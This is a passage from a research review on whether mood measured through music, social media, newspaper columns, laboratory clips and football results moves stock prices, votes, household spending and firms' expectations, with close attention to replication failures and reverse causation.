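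When the positivity of a country's music rose by one standard deviation, stock returns were 8.1 basis points higher that week and 7.0 lower the next. The first-week gain was about a quarter of that in the Facebook study, whose sample included the financial crisis, when share prices moved much more. The pattern was stronger in countries that restricted short selling in early 2020, as one would expect when arbitrage is limited.

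Weiberg and Heldmann (2026), in *Music sentiment and stock returns*, repeated the analysis with the same method and then extended it to 2021–2024. These are their main coefficients, which are not in basis points but can be compared with one another:

| | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Music mood and returns in the same week | +7.48 | +2.97 |
| Music mood and returns in the next week | −5.47 | −0.12 (not significant) |
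| Strength of music mood, positive or negative, and volatility | +2.27 | −0.53 (not significant) |
| Music mood and government bond returns in the same week | −0.69 | +1.79 |

The original results held up for the original years. The same-week coefficient was 60 per cent smaller in the later years. Music mood also swung more widely in those years, so the effect of a typical swing fell by less, probably a little under half. The reversal disappeared, and the relationship with bonds changed direction.

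The reversal is the main evidence that mood moved prices. Suppose an inflation figure is unexpectedly low. Share prices rise because interest rates will probably be lower, and people play happier songs because they are pleased that their shopping will cost less. Prices and music then rise in the same week without either affecting the other. This price rise should last because the good news is real, whereas a rise caused by mood alone should reverse. A correlation without a reversal therefore looks like the effect of news, and in that case changing the songs would not move share prices.

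Weiberg and Heldmann prefer this explanation, since inflation and interest rates dominated markets after 2020, but they mention two others. Prices may now correct within days or hours, too quickly to show up in weekly data. Or songs may have become a worse measure of listeners' moods, because Spotify's algorithms increasingly determine what people hear.

Weiberg and Heldmann also ran the regression in the other direction, using returns to predict music. In both periods, people played more positive songs in weeks when shares rose, and in 2017–2020 the previous week's returns also predicted music. Edmans and colleagues had used daily data to try to establish which came first, and found that changes in music preceded changes in prices. But Weiberg and Heldmann left daily results out of their paper because they found that these depended too much on the exact choice of method.

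### Investors' own posts

Most Facebook and Spotify users do not trade shares on a given day. Studies of investors' posts better reflect the people whose trades set prices, but they measure opinions about shares more than general mood.

In *GIFfluence*, Gu, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2025) studied the GIFs (short looping animations) that investors post on Stocktwits, a social network for discussing shares. Users can label a post "bullish" if they expect prices to rise or "bearish" if they expect a fall. Gu and colleagues scored each GIF by subtracting its bearish labels from its bullish ones and dividing by the number of times it had appeared. A rocket GIF that appeared in 100 posts, 70 of them labelled bullish and 10 bearish, would score 0.6. The day's index is the average score of all the GIFs posted that day, including those in posts without a label.

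From September 2020 to October 2024, a rise of one standard deviation in this index was associated with an S&P 500 return 27.3 basis points higher the same day and 126.5 basis points lower over the next month. The second figure is far larger than any other in this literature. Gu and colleagues suggest that some of the overpricing existed before that day, so the later fall corrected more than one day's optimism. The sample also covers only about 50 months, which is short for estimating monthly returns.

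The GIF index seems to be related to mood. It was lower on cloudy days and when lockdowns became stricter, and it had no significant relationship with companies' earnings news. But its scores come from investors' predictions about share prices, so it mainly measures investor sentiment. *More than Words*, a Federal Reserve paper by Adams, Ajello and colleagues (2023), reports that the tone of overnight Twitter posts helps predict the next day's returns, but those posts were about finance, so the paper has the same limitation here.

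### The claim that Twitter mood predicts the Dow

The most famous study in this area, Bollen, Mao and Zeng's *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (2010), did use general mood. The researchers measured the tone of Twitter posts with two programs, one that scored posts as positive or negative and another that scored them on six dimensions, which they called Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. They then tested whether any of these scores improved predictions of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. Calm did, and in the version published in 2011 a forecasting model that used it predicted whether the index would rise or fall with 86.7 per cent accuracy. News organisations around the world covered the result, and the researchers worked with a hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, to trade on it.

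Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce Bollen and colleagues' finding. They bought Twitter data for the same months of 2008, which gave them about 90 per cent of the original posts, and scored the posts with publicly available programs. They found no effect of mood. They also noticed that Bollen and colleagues had left out all posts from 2007 and early 2008 without giving a reason. After restoring these posts, Lachanski and Pav still found no significant relationship.

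One likely explanation is that the original study ran 49 tests, trying seven statistical models for each of seven mood scores. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, one would expect two or three to be significant by chance even if mood had no effect. Happiness, the score that matters most here, was significant in only one of its seven models.

Lachanski and Pav could not use the original scoring program, which was private, so their failure does not prove that the program found nothing. But the hedge fund closed within a year of starting, and its assets sold for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Lachanski and Pav are also sceptical of the Facebook result, but they say few of their criticisms apply to it, because Karabulut used a single measure that somebody else had designed.

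### The tone of newspaper columns

Newspaper records go back much further. Tetlock analysed columns published from 1984 to 1999 under the title "Abreast of the Market", the *Wall Street Journal*'s daily report on the previous day's trading. He used a program to count the words in each column that fell into 77 categories, then used a statistical procedure to find the combination of categories that varied most from day to day. This combination consisted mainly of negative words and words that imply weakness, so he called it pessimism.

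When pessimism in the column was one standard deviation higher than usual, the Dow fell by 8.1 basis points the next day and regained 6.8 over the rest of the week. The column came out on newswires just after the market closed, and investors might have been slow to react to facts in it. To give readers time to absorb the news, Tetlock repeated the test with returns from 10 a.m. the next day, and the Dow still fell by 6.2 basis points. The effect was much weaker in the first half of the period than in the 1990s.

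García's 2013 study covered two *New York Times* financial columns over a much longer period. According to Karabulut, García found that a change of one standard deviation in tone was associated with a change of 12 basis points in the next day's returns during recessions and only 3.5 at other times. Investors may be more easily influenced when they are already nervous. Lachana and Schröder found that the tone of market articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment website, was also temporarily related to returns.

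In all these studies, the column could reflect investors' mood without affecting it. In an ideal experiment, two journalists with different temperaments would write about the same day's events, and the newspaper would choose at random which version to print. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2011) uses something close to this. From 1970 to 2007, 25 journalists took turns writing "Abreast of the Market", often on a fixed schedule. During much of the second half of 1972, for example, Hillery wrote from Monday to Thursday and Rosenberg wrote on Fridays. If returns differ depending on who wrote the column, after allowing for the day of the week and other influences, the most likely reason is something in the writing.

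More than a third of the journalists had a significant average effect on returns, either on the day of publication or the day after. For a few, the effect was as large as 40 basis points, but they had written relatively few columns. The journalists also affected how the market responded to its own recent movements. After a rise of 100 basis points, the Dow tended to fall by 21 basis points if Karen Talley wrote the column and to rise by 32 if David McLean did.

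Editors might have chosen certain writers after a crash, which could make those writers seem to affect prices. To address this, Dougal and colleagues predicted who would write each column from who had written the day before and on the same day a week earlier, and used these predictions in place of the actual writers. The journalists' effects remained jointly significant, although the results for individuals became weaker. They also found that returns were unrelated to who would write the column one or two days later, as expected, since a column that nobody has read yet should not move the market.

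The typical effect was probably small. The model explained 2.8 per cent of the variation in daily returns without the journalists' names and 3.8 per cent with them. The names add 50 variables to a regression on 9,592 days, which would raise that share by about 0.5 percentage points by chance even if the names were irrelevant. Daily returns had a standard deviation of 101 basis points, so the remaining 0.5 points correspond to a columnist effect with a standard deviation of about 7 basis points. This rough estimate is close to Tetlock's and fits Dougal and colleagues' description of a market that moves "a few basis points" with the columnist.

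This is the best evidence in the literature that the way somebody writes can move a whole market, but it is weaker evidence about mood. Market returns did tend to be lower on the day of publication and higher the next day for journalists who used more negative words, as the theory predicts. But when Dougal and colleagues included the number of negative words in the regression, the differences between journalists hardly changed. Something else about the writing seems to have mattered more, perhaps which facts each journalist chose or how they explained them. The column was also about the stock market and read by investors, so a gloomy account of yesterday's trading changes what its readers think about shares. A sad post about a lost dog could affect prices only through incidental mood.

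### Reverse causation and common news

Outside the columnist study, the strongest reason for doubt is reverse causation, since prices may change mood rather than the other way round. There is plenty of evidence that prices do affect mood. Tetlock found that a 1 per cent fall in the Dow raised the next column's pessimism by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation. Falls affect columns more than rises do. In Tuck School of Business' *When Journalists Talk, the Market Listens*, García says columnists don't seem very upbeat on good days but "really play up the bad returns" on bad ones.

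*Market Signals from Social Media* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined millions of posts from Stocktwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha between 2013 and 2021. Share prices usually rose in the five days before a day of high optimism, and they fell back over the next 20 trading days. Optimism dropped after sharp market falls but did not increase after sharp rises.

Because rising prices can also improve mood, even a reversal is less convincing as evidence that mood moved prices. Suppose a large pension fund buys shares in a hurry and pushes prices up by 30 basis points. Investors see the rise and post cheerful messages. When the fund stops buying, prices return to their earlier level. A researcher would see high optimism and high prices followed by a fall, although optimism had no effect on prices. Controlling for past returns, as most of these studies do, reduces the problem but can't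 remove it when mood and prices change on the same day.

News that affects both mood and prices can also produce a correlation between them, as in the example of the inflation figure. Facebook's index reached its lowest point in mid-September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The collapse is enough to explain why shares did badly that week, without any effect of mood on prices.

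The best answer to this objection comes from companies with separate shares in two countries. Unilever, for example, had Dutch and British shares with equal claims on the same profits, so news about the company should have affected both equally. Karabulut found that when Dutch Facebook users became happier relative to British ones by one standard deviation, Unilever's Dutch shares rose by 33 basis points relative to its British shares. For Reed Elsevier, a publisher with a similar structure, the rise was 48 basis points. This fits the idea that local mood affects local investors. But Karabulut found no significant effect for the two British-Australian companies in the sample, Rio Tinto and BHP Billiton. News about one country's economy could still affect both its investors' mood and their demand for shares.

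### Short samples and fading effects

Social media and streaming data cover only a few years, and publication bias inflates the results of small samples most. The Facebook estimate had a standard error of 5 basis points, so it had to reach about 10 to be statistically significant. Tetlock's estimate was smaller. It came from a sample almost four times as long and had a standard error of about 2 basis points, so a much smaller effect could be statistically significant.

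Using many countries helps less than it seems. The replication of the music study has more than 8,000 observations in each period, one for each country and week, but only 209 separate weeks. Countries share songs and news, and their stock markets move together. Weiberg and Heldmann control for the world market's return, but their standard errors do not account for the remaining correlation between countries in the same week. Their results, including the significant effect that remained after 2020, may therefore be less certain than they appear.

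Real effects can fade once traders know about them, as with the published trading patterns whose returns fell by more than half. This may partly explain the weaker results for music after 2020, although the change in the economy is at least as likely a cause. Nobody can check whether the Facebook effect has faded, because the index no longer exists.

The profits were small even before any fading. Tetlock tested a simple strategy of buying the Dow after columns with few negative words and betting against it after columns with many. It earned an average of 4.4 basis points a day, or 7.3 per cent a year, before trading costs, which could have wiped out the profit. Cookson and colleagues report an average excess return of 4.6 per cent a year from a strategy based on both optimism and investors' attention to the market.

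Strategies like these would also hinder anyone trying to move prices by changing mood, because a fund that sells when posts become unusually cheerful will sell even if an altered feed caused the change.

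## Laboratory markets in which traders' mood is changed on purpose

Studies of posts and songs can rarely rule out reverse causation. Studies of football results and the weather can, but Gotsman, Noussair and Qu (2026) object in *Emotions and market activity* that these studies assume traders' moods changed without showing it. Shares might also rise on a sunny day because more people go out and spend money.

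A laboratory market avoids all three problems. Researchers create an asset whose value they know, put the traders in a chosen mood, and compare prices with those in otherwise identical markets where traders are in a different mood. Prices can't have caused the difference in mood, because the researchers created it before trading began.

### An asset with a known value

Most of these experiments use a design that Vernon Smith and two co-authors introduced in 1988. In the *Bubbling with Excitement* version (Andrade, Odean and Lin, 2016), nine students trade shares over a computer network for 15 rounds. After each round, every share pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, with equal probability. The average dividend is 24 cents, so a share is worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start. It loses 24 cents of value each round and is worthless at the end.

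The current value appears on every trader's screen, yet prices in such markets usually rise far above it and then crash. Andrade and colleagues measured the size of a bubble as the average gap between price and value:

magnitude = (1/15) × Σ(Pᵣ − fᵣ)

Pᵣ is the average price in round r, and fᵣ is the true value of a share in that round. If shares always traded at their true value, the magnitude would be 0.

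### Comedy, chase scenes and horror films

Lahav and Meer ran what seems to be the first experiment of this kind and had written up the results by 2010. According to Gotsman and colleagues, some participants watched a five-minute comedy video before trading and others watched nothing. Prices were higher after the comedy, but there were only four sessions. If each condition had two sessions, both comedy sessions would have higher prices than the other two by chance one time in six.

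Andrade and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. After three practice rounds, participants watched a clip of about five minutes while the experimenter supposedly prepared the trading program. They were told the clip was for a different study, and only 11 of 432 later guessed its real purpose. Few are therefore likely to have discounted their mood the way people did when Schwarz and Clore reminded them of the weather.

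The draft that Andrade and colleagues circulated in 2013 covers 48 markets. The average value of a share over the 15 rounds is 192 cents, so adding 192 to the magnitude gives the average price:

| Clip | Markets | Magnitude of bubble (cents) | Average price (cents) | Largest gap between price and value (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting (chase scenes) | 24 | 285 | 477 | 512 |
| Neutral (historical documentary) | 8 | 166 | 358 | 315 |
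| Frightening (horror film) | 8 | 186 | 378 | 382 |
| Sad (dramas) | 8 | 198 | 390 | 357 |

Shares sold for nearly twice their value even after the documentary. The average price after the chase scenes was a third higher than that (about 3,300 basis points). The differences between the other three groups were not statistically significant. The published version has 55 markets and compares excitement with calm and fear. It also reports the largest bubbles after exciting clips, which included scenes from *Mr. & Mrs. Smith*, according to a Berkeley press release, *Stock market bubbles* (2015).

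To find out why, Andrade and colleagues ran six more markets in which some traders had watched a chase scene and others the documentary. After the third round, 98 traders predicted the next two prices. The excited traders expected the price to rise by 19 cents in the next round and 37 cents over two rounds, while the others expected a fall of 4 cents and then a rise of 1. Both groups had seen the same prices, so excitement seems to have made traders more confident that a rise would continue. If so, it would have the largest effect in a market that is already rising, where buyers push the price up further and seem to confirm their own forecasts.

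Breaban and Noussair (2018), in *Emotional State and Market Behavior*, measured traders' emotions instead of changing them, using software to read their faces before and during trading in a market of the same type. Positive feelings were associated with buying and overpricing, and fear with selling and falling prices. Gotsman and colleagues, who include Noussair, report that a sale was more likely in the five seconds after a trader's face became more fearful.

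Feelings during trading may be reactions to prices. Measuring mood before the market opens rules this out, but people who arrive cheerful may differ from others in ways that also affect how they trade, such as confidence. Vamossy (2024), in *Social Media Emotions and Market Behavior*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. When investors' posts before the market opened showed more fear, weaker price movements followed. This supports the correlation, but it has the same weakness as evidence that mood affects prices.

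### Pleasant feelings and arousal

Psychologists often rate feelings by how pleasant they are and by their level of arousal, which means how stirred up or energised a person is. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but excitement involves much more arousal. Fear also involves high arousal, but it is unpleasant.

In the experiments by Andrade and colleagues, exciting chase scenes produced larger bubbles than either calm, pleasant clips or horror films, which are arousing but unpleasant. This suggests that a feeling has to be both pleasant and arousing to inflate prices.

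The comparison with fear is less clear than this suggests, because 30 per cent of the students who watched the horror clips said their main feeling was excitement, pleasure or enthusiasm. Students who watched the frightening or sad clips also reported on their questionnaires how intense their chosen feeling was, but intensity is not quite the same as arousal, since someone can be intensely sad without being energised.

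A later experiment doesn't fit the pattern well. Lahav and Meer (2022), in *The effect of induced mood on traders' preferences in asset markets*, put some traders in a good mood and others in a bad one, and both moods were associated with larger overpricing. The pleasantness of the mood can't explain this, but arousal might if both procedures increased it.

An index that counts positive and negative words, as Facebook's did, can miss the difference between excitement and contentment, because "thrilled" and "peaceful" both count as positive. Suppose a one-point rise in the index comes from excitement on half of all happy days and from contentment on the other half, and that excitement raises prices by 20 basis points while contentment has no effect. A researcher would estimate an effect of 10 basis points, which is too low for the excited days and too high for the contented ones. A firm that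 filled its feed with soothing posts would raise the index but not prices, so it would earn nothing from the change.

Trading can also generate arousal by itself. In *Trading institutions, emotional arousal, and overbidding*, Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki (2026) found that a winning bid in an investment task produced more arousal in a market setting, especially when the purchase turned out to be very profitable. An outside influence on mood would have to compete with these reactions.

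### The failure to replicate the excitement effect

All of this depends heavily on the result for exciting clips, which has not held up. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests from four prominent laboratory studies, including the one by Andrade and colleagues. They ran 166 new markets with 1,544 participants. They also preregistered their methods, committing to them in advance so that they could not keep adjusting the analysis until an effect appeared.

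Only 3 of the 14 results originally reported as significant replicated, and the average effect was 2.9 per cent of the original size. The effect of excitement did not replicate, and Huber and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. They did confirm that bubbles shrink as traders gain experience and that cognitive skills help explain who trades successfully, so their markets could show real effects.

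One likely reason for the failure is that the original study had few markets. The nine people in each market produced a single price history, so the 432 participants provided only 48 independent observations, eight of them for the documentary. The standard errors in the 2013 draft imply that the price difference between exciting and neutral clips had to reach about 66 cents, or 18 per cent of the price, to be statistically significant. Any significant estimate was therefore likely to overstate the effect.

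Gotsman and colleagues tried to change mood with virtual-reality headsets instead. They ran 33 sessions, each with five to eight people, for a total of 247 undergraduates. Depending on the session, participants surfed among tropical islands, crossed a canyon on a tightrope or sat in a field of flowers. They then traded shares for 15 minutes. Each share paid a single dividend at the end and was worth 92 francs (the laboratory's currency) on average.

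On a scale from 1 to 5, the surfing video raised joviality by 0.28 points, about a quarter of an individual standard deviation, and the tightrope video raised fear by 0.36 points, about half of one. But average prices did not differ significantly. They were lowest in the happy sessions, at 265 francs, compared with 286 in the fearful sessions and 298 in the neutral ones. There was also no difference in the first three minutes, when the mood should have been strongest.

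This null result is weak evidence because prices varied widely between sessions. The reported p-values imply that the data are compatible with anything from happiness lowering prices by about 70 per cent to raising them by about 50 per cent. The effect that Andrade and colleagues reported is well within that range, so the replication by Huber and colleagues is stronger evidence against it. Within the same session, traders who were more jovial beforehand did trade at slightly higher prices, as expected, by about 6 francs for each standard deviation of joviality.

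The relationship was clearer in the other direction, from earnings to mood. For every extra 1,000 francs ($3.33) that traders earned, their joviality rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points and their fear fell by about 0.1. Gotsman and colleagues conclude that emotions and prices are correlated mainly because markets affect emotions. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because they assigned the videos to sessions but did not assign earnings. A confident or skilful trader might both earn more and end up happier.

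Some of the same students then traded in a second market, where those who had become more fearful during the first traded more often and at higher prices. Breaban and Noussair had found the opposite for fear.

Psychological theory doesn't settle whether good moods should make people take more risks or fewer. Good moods may make people more optimistic about uncertain outcomes, and so readier to take risks. But happy people may also avoid risks to protect their mood. In experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and colleagues prompted participants with positive or negative experiences and found no systematic effect on their willingness to take risks. Participants who were already in a better mood did take more risks, but this is a correlation, as with the traders' faces.

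Since the replication failed, the original experiments show only that mood might affect prices. They had seemed to establish that it does, though not by how much.

### From nine students to a stock market

Even if exciting clips did inflate bubbles in the laboratory, several features of these markets would exaggerate the effect. The traders are students with little experience, and experience is one of the few things that reliably shrinks bubbles. In the markets of Andrade and colleagues, the nine traders also start with a lot of cash. They have $129.60 between them, while the 18 shares they hold are worth $64.80 in total. Earlier researchers had designed this arrangement to make bubbles as large as possible.

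Traders in these markets cannot sell short, so one who knows that the price is absurdly high can only sell the few shares they own. There are also no professional funds. Arbitrage is therefore far more limited than in the market for large companies' shares, although the market for small, volatile companies' shares is closer to these laboratory markets.

The mood treatment is also unrealistic. In the main experiments, everyone in the market watches the same type of clip, minutes before trading and with nothing else to do. A feed would reach only some investors, and many other things would affect their mood that day. The six mixed markets come closer to this, but Andrade and colleagues did not include their prices in the comparison.

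However, laboratory results could understate the effect of a small influence that lasts for weeks. Traders in a laboratory see a clip only once, and Gotsman and colleagues found no remaining effect of their videos on mood by the end of the 15-minute market, whereas a feed can affect people again every morning.

The greatest difficulty is that laboratory markets are far too noisy to measure effects of the size that matter in real ones. Suppose the effect of excitement is 2.9 per cent of what Andrade and colleagues reported, which is the average in the replications. The price difference of 119 cents would then shrink to between 3 and 4 cents, about 1 per cent of the price. None of these experiments could detect so small a difference, but it is twice the stock market fall that follows elimination from the World Cup.

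Researchers would need nearly 100,000 markets in each condition to detect an effect of 20 basis points, the top of the plausible range for an ordinary shift in national mood, even if prices varied no more than they did in Andrade and colleagues' markets. At nine traders per market, that is almost 900,000 students for each type of clip.

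## Whether mood changes votes, spending and business decisions

A system could also gain from people's moods without trading shares, by winning votes for a political party or increasing sales for a shop or lottery. Traders can make money by pushing a share price back down after cheerful buyers raise it, but there is no similar profit in cancelling out a cheerful person's vote. A change in mood too small to matter in a market might therefore matter in an election, if mood changes votes at all.

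### College football and votes for incumbents

*Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (Healy, Malhotra and Mo, 2010) used American university football results to test whether happier people are more likely to vote for the incumbent party. It found that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent party an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote.

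An earlier draft, *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?*, covers the home counties of 62 football teams and elections for president, senator and governor from 1964 to 2006. Healy and colleagues predicted the incumbent party's share of each county's vote from its share in the previous election, the office at stake, the county's population and economy, and the football results. Each win in the last two games before the election added about 1.1 percentage points to the incumbent party's share.

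A strong team's home county might differ from others in ways that also affect its votes, so the researchers used betting odds to isolate the surprising part of each result. A team that bookmakers favour by 20 points has about a 92.5 per cent chance of winning, so a win counts as 0.075 of a win more than expected and a defeat as 0.925 of a win less. This measure gave the estimate of 1.6 points. Its p-value of 0.008 implies a standard error of about 0.6, so the data are compatible with a true effect of 0.4 to 2.8 points.

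Several details fit the theory. Games played after the election had no effect on the vote. The effect of a win was about 2.4 points for the 20 teams with the largest crowds. Healy and colleagues also surveyed people during a 2009 college basketball tournament and found that surprising wins raised approval of President Obama. This effect shrank when the survey made people more aware of the reasons for their mood, much as a reminder about the weather reduced the effect of mood in Schwarz and Clore's experiment.

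But 1.6 points is a large effect for a football match. In surveys the draft cites, between 10 and 15 per cent of voters said they had decided in the last two weeks before the election. If these were the only voters who could change their minds, a ninth to a sixth of them, counting those who don't follow football, would have to switch sides because of one result. Healy and colleagues suspect that more people decide late than admit it, which would make that fraction smaller.

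### The dispute over the football result

Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes doubted the finding from the start because an effect seemed unlikely and journals would probably not have published a null result. They couldn't rerun 50 years of elections, so they tested other predictions that should hold if football changes votes. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, stronger in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state, and stronger when the incumbent is personally seeking re-election. Professional football should also affect votes. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, their summary of the dispute, reports that none of these predictions held.

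Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2015), in *Determining false-positives requires considering the totality of evidence*, replied that Fowler and Montagnes had ignored the betting odds and the basketball survey. For the original result to be a fluke, they argued, the teams would have to have been systematically lucky in both games before elections. This is a fair defence against the charge that strong teams explain the result, but it doesn't rule out chance, because a chance finding would consist of this kind of luck.

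Malhotra and Mo then repeated the analysis with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber, using more elections and a preregistered plan. They also re-examined studies of droughts, floods and tornadoes, and concluded in *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* that each "replicates well in some areas and poorly in others". The football estimates became weaker but mostly stayed in the expected direction.

Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the data were not new. Suppose 1,000 old observations show an effect of 1.6 points by luck, and 400 new ones show an effect of zero. The combined estimate is 1.1 points, although the new observations don't support the effect. When Fowler and Montagnes looked only at elections after 2006, most of the estimates had the wrong sign, and they could reject an effect as large as the original one.

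The two sides also disagree about which elections count as new data. Graham and colleagues wanted to include those from 1980 to 1984, because the original study had no betting odds for those years. Fowler and Montagnes answered that the original study had already used those elections without the odds, and that the registered plan had listed them as old data. Their argument is stronger, because a lucky run of results would affect both versions of the analysis. Graham and colleagues accept in *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested, but say that their critics overstate the case.

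In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he doesn't believe the effect is exactly zero, but thinks there is too little data to learn much about it without a strong theory.

Evidence from Ireland also counts against the original American figure. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, studied Gaelic football and hurling, the country's most popular sports, whose county teams closely match electoral districts. They compared 111 matches played in the week before an election with the results of nearly 15,000 candidacies since 1922. Incumbents did not gain from a win, and in general elections they did about a point worse after wins than after defeats. The results ruled out a benefit to incumbents as large as the American one, but the margin of error was too wide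 to rule it out for candidates from governing parties.

The same paper compares people who answered a political survey shortly before a match with people who answered shortly after. Match results had no reliable effect on how much people liked the prime minister. Müller and Kneafsey suggest, as one possible explanation, that matches are so important in Ireland that people know why they are in a good or bad mood.

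Opinions may be slightly easier to move than votes. In *The Political Relevance of Irrelevant Events* (2017), Busby, Druckman and Fredendall reported that a football result affected political opinions. Busby and Druckman then repeated the study. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed, because the effect appeared for only a limited set of the opinions they measured. According to Müller and Kneafsey, the largest effect Busby and Druckman reported was about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

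A newer study, *Do Politically Irrelevant Events Cause Conflict?*, supports the idea that sport can affect politics. It covers 15,102 close matches in European football and events in the home countries of the African players who took part. Narrow defeats led to more peaceful protests than draws did, and temporarily reduced trust in the country's leader, but riots and armed conflict did not increase. Narrow wins had no matching effect. Share prices show the same asymmetry, whereas Healy and colleagues found that wins helped incumbents about as much as defeats hurt them.

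Studies of floods and droughts are less useful for measuring the effect of mood, even where incumbents lose votes afterwards. A disaster lets voters see how well the government copes, and *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that even fully rational voters would therefore change their votes. Football results don't give voters this information, which is why so much of the debate depends on them. The effect of a win on votes is probably well below one percentage point and could be zero.

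### Optimism and household spending

Economists can test whether optimism changes spending by studying what happens when a new party wins the White House. Supporters of the winning party suddenly become more hopeful about the economy and supporters of the losing party become less hopeful, although both groups live in the same economy.

*Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) compares counties that lean towards different parties. It found large shifts in optimism about economic policy after the 2008 and 2016 elections. When the president's party loses, people in counties that favour it become much less optimistic than people elsewhere, as Mian and colleagues describe in an earlier abstract. If optimism drove spending, shops in those counties should have lost sales relative to shops elsewhere, but the paper found no matching change in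 administrative records of household spending.

Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, studied surveys conducted around the time of 12 presidential elections since 1980. They separated people's expectations for the country, such as national unemployment, from expectations for themselves, such as their own chance of losing their job. When the presidency changed hands, expectations for the country reversed sharply along party lines, but expectations about people's own finances and jobs barely moved. Those personal expectations matter more when somebody is deciding whether to buy a car.

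The surveys rarely recorded which party people supported, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as age, education and income. Where they could check, they were right only 56.7 per cent of the time. Errors this frequent make differences between the parties' supporters look smaller. But they should do so about equally for national and personal expectations, so they can't easily explain why only the national expectations changed.

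Kamdar and Ray (2023), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, disagree. Using survey and consumption data, they argue that political affiliation is central to what households buy as well as what they expect. They also find that optimism is very persistent except when the White House changes hands, when optimists become pessimists and vice versa. Even if they are right about consumption, they are describing beliefs that can last for years, and a feed that improved people's mood for an afternoon would not have the same effect.

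Unlike mood, these swings are also about something specific. A new president may cut a supporter's taxes, and Wang and colleagues found that people who expected to benefit personally from future policies were more optimistic about the whole economy. The lack of any change in spending is more striking as a result, because a belief with some basis in fact should have a larger effect than a passing good mood. Investors may behave differently. Wang and colleagues cite research by Meeuwis and others in which partisan beliefs affected how people invested in shares, which makes sense because a portfolio's value depends more on the national economy than a grocery bill does.

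### Lottery tickets after wins and sunny days

Gambling should be more sensitive to mood than most spending, because people buy lottery tickets on impulse, for small sums, and without thinking much about the economy. Otto and Eichstaedt (2018), in *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior*, tested this with daily ticket sales in New York and Chicago. They included only games with fixed odds and prizes, so a ticket was worth the same every day.

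Their theory is that mood depends on surprises. For each of a city's professional sports teams, they kept a running estimate of its chance of winning, which they updated after every game:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

A win counts as 1 and a defeat as 0, so if a team with an estimate of 0.40 wins, the surprise is 0.60 and the new estimate is 0.46. Otto and Eichstaedt added up the surprises for all the teams that played that day, and calculated the surprise in sunshine the same way. They measured mood with a program that rated how positive 5.2 million Twitter posts were.

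Across six metropolitan areas, posts were happier when results were better than expected. In New York and Chicago, people also bought more lottery tickets on days when the posts were happier. Otto and Eichstaedt developed their analysis on 2012 data and then tested it on 2013 data, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by trying many methods.

The New York analysis has 59,492 observations, but they come from 163 postal areas on 365 days, and the whole city shares the same sports results, so the effective sample is smaller than that number suggests. As with share prices on sunny days, there is also a simpler explanation than mood. People may go out more in good weather and after big wins, and so pass more shops that sell lottery tickets.

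Mood may also affect decisions with much longer-lasting consequences. *Soccer Scores, Short-Term Mood and Fertility* compares football results in Spanish provinces with births nine months later. When the most popular local team lost a match that it had at least a two-thirds chance of winning, births fell by about 0.8 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with stricter controls. Unexpected wins had no effect. Some couples may only have delayed conception by a month or two.

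### Football tournaments and German firms

Managers have more information than most voters and more reason to get their forecasts right. The ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, regularly asks companies how business is going and what they expect. Its *Football World Cups and European Championships Barely Improved Sentiment* (2024) reports that firms were 1.1 per cent more likely to expect better business in the six months before the 2006 World Cup, which Germany hosted. After the tournament, they were also 1.1 per cent more likely to describe their current situation as good. Their expectations did not change during or after the tournament.

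Even these small changes may not be due to mood. A hotel or brewery in a host country has good reason to expect more customers, and it may get them. The figures also come from firms' survey answers, and a manager who gives a more optimistic answer won't necessarily hire anyone.

Real news has a much larger effect. Dovern and Wohlrabe, in *The Causal Effects of Trump's Reelection on Business Expectations of German Firms*, compared manufacturers that answered the same survey before and after the 2024 American election. Manufacturers were 12 percentage points more likely to have negative expectations after the election. The change came mainly from exporters, especially those exposed to the American economy, and from firms that had not expected Trump to win. Firms also cut their planned investment, so the election affected their plans as well as their expectations. This looks like a sensible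 response to the risk of losing American customers.

Workers may be more easily influenced than managers. IZA's *Soccer motivates the unemployed* describes a study by Doerrenberg and Siegloch, which covered World Cups and European Championships from 1984 to 2010 and found that unemployed Germans were more motivated to work after a tournament. But motivation is also an attitude, and they would still need an employer to hire them.

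### Why an uncorrected push can matter more

These behaviours differ in how quickly an effect of mood would fade and in whether anything would reverse it:

| Behaviour | Estimated effect | How long it lasts | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes after a local football win | +1.6 points in the original study, probably much less | Days (games two weeks before the vote had no significant effect) | Nothing until the next election |
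| Spending after a change of president | None in spending records | Optimism can last for years | Household budgets |
| Lottery sales on happier days | Higher sales | Measured from day to day | Nothing returns the money, though players may spend less later |
| Births after a surprise defeat | −0.6 to −0.8 per cent | Births nine months later | Couples may conceive later |
| German firms' views around the 2006 World Cup | +1.1 per cent | Months, with no later effect on expectations | The firm's own sales and orders |
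| Share prices after an ordinary football defeat | −5 to −21 basis points | Partial recovery the next day | Other traders |

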